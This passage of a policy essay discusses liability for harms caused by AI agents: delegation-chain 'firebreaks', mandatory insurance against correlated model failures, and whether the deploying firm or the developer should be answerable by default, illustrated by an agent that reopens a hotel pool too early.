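Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes three approaches to liability for AI agents: assigning blame and deterring harm, letting markets govern, and compensating victims quickly. It argues for combining them. Each of the main proposals for closing liability gaps serves some of these aims better than others.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability in a long chain of delegation should follow the contracts. The user would hold the first agent liable, the first agent would recover from the second, and so on. Because the user cannot inspect agents far down the chain, they also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human for new authority.

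A firebreak before the pool reopened would have required either the company behind the agent to accept the whole risk or the agent to wake a manager. That would have given the hotel one company to pursue. It would also have made someone consider the risk before any harm occurred, which ordinary liability law does only indirectly.

But an AI agent has no money, so its acceptance of liability is worth only as much as the assets of the company behind it. A company with $10,000 in the bank can accept unlimited liability at every firebreak and go bankrupt after the first accident. Asking the manager to approve instead is not much safer if he sees only "Reopen pool? Chemist advises four hours" and approves it half asleep. He would then be a moral crumple zone, which Tomašev and colleagues want to avoid. A firebreak therefore needs proof that a company accepting liability has the funds to cover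 it, and any person asked to approve must be properly informed.

### Mandatory insurance

A firm could prove it has the funds by carrying insurance, which most US states already require of drivers. The guest would get her money even if the firm went bankrupt. Insurers could also charge less to firms whose agents measure the chlorine before reopening a pool.

AI failures are difficult to insure against because they may happen together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects 100 claims a year and will pay between about $80 million and $120 million in 19 years out of 20. Now suppose all the firms use the same model, and once a century a bad update causes an accident at every one of them. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays $10 billion in one year and nothing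 in the other 99.

Few insurers could survive that year, and none has a century of data on which to base the price. Since January 2026, US insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI harm from general liability policies. If a government required cover that insurers would not sell, it would in effect ban the activity. It could start by requiring cover for uses that resemble existing insured risks, such as pool maintenance, and act as insurer of last resort for failures that hit thousands of firms at once.

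### Making the deploying firm answerable by default

A simpler rule would make the firm that uses an AI agent liable to anyone the agent injures, regardless of who gave the bad advice or how careful the firm had been. The firm could then recover from its suppliers. The guest would not need to understand how the agent worked or find out which company's model it had consulted. Employers already have similar liability for their employees' negligence. The rule would also place liability on the firm that chose the helpers, earned the fee and could have measured the water.

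This rule can leave the company best able to prevent an error with little reason to do so. Suppose the model provider has 10,000 customers like this firm, each with a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of a $400,000 injury from a wrong dose. The expected harm is $4 million a year. The provider could halve that by spending $1 million a year, preventing $2 million in harm. But if the cap in its contracts leaves it paying only 1.5% of each loss, the improvement saves it just $30,000 a year. It then has no financial reason to make the improvement unless customers will pay for a safer model, which they can hardly do if they can't tell which model is safer.

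The opposite default would make the developer liable. A second model law from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would do this without requiring proof of negligence or a defect, but only for catastrophic harms. If such a rule covered ordinary injuries, the developer would pay even when a firm had ignored its warnings and never measured the water, and the firm would have less reason to be careful.

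The firm should therefore be liable to the guest first, because she can find it and it controls what happens at the pool. It should also be able to recover the provider's full share, regardless of the standard terms. The two companies could still dispute the size of each share, and the outcome would depend on whether their records show what the agent asked, what each adviser knew, and who decided that four hours was enough.
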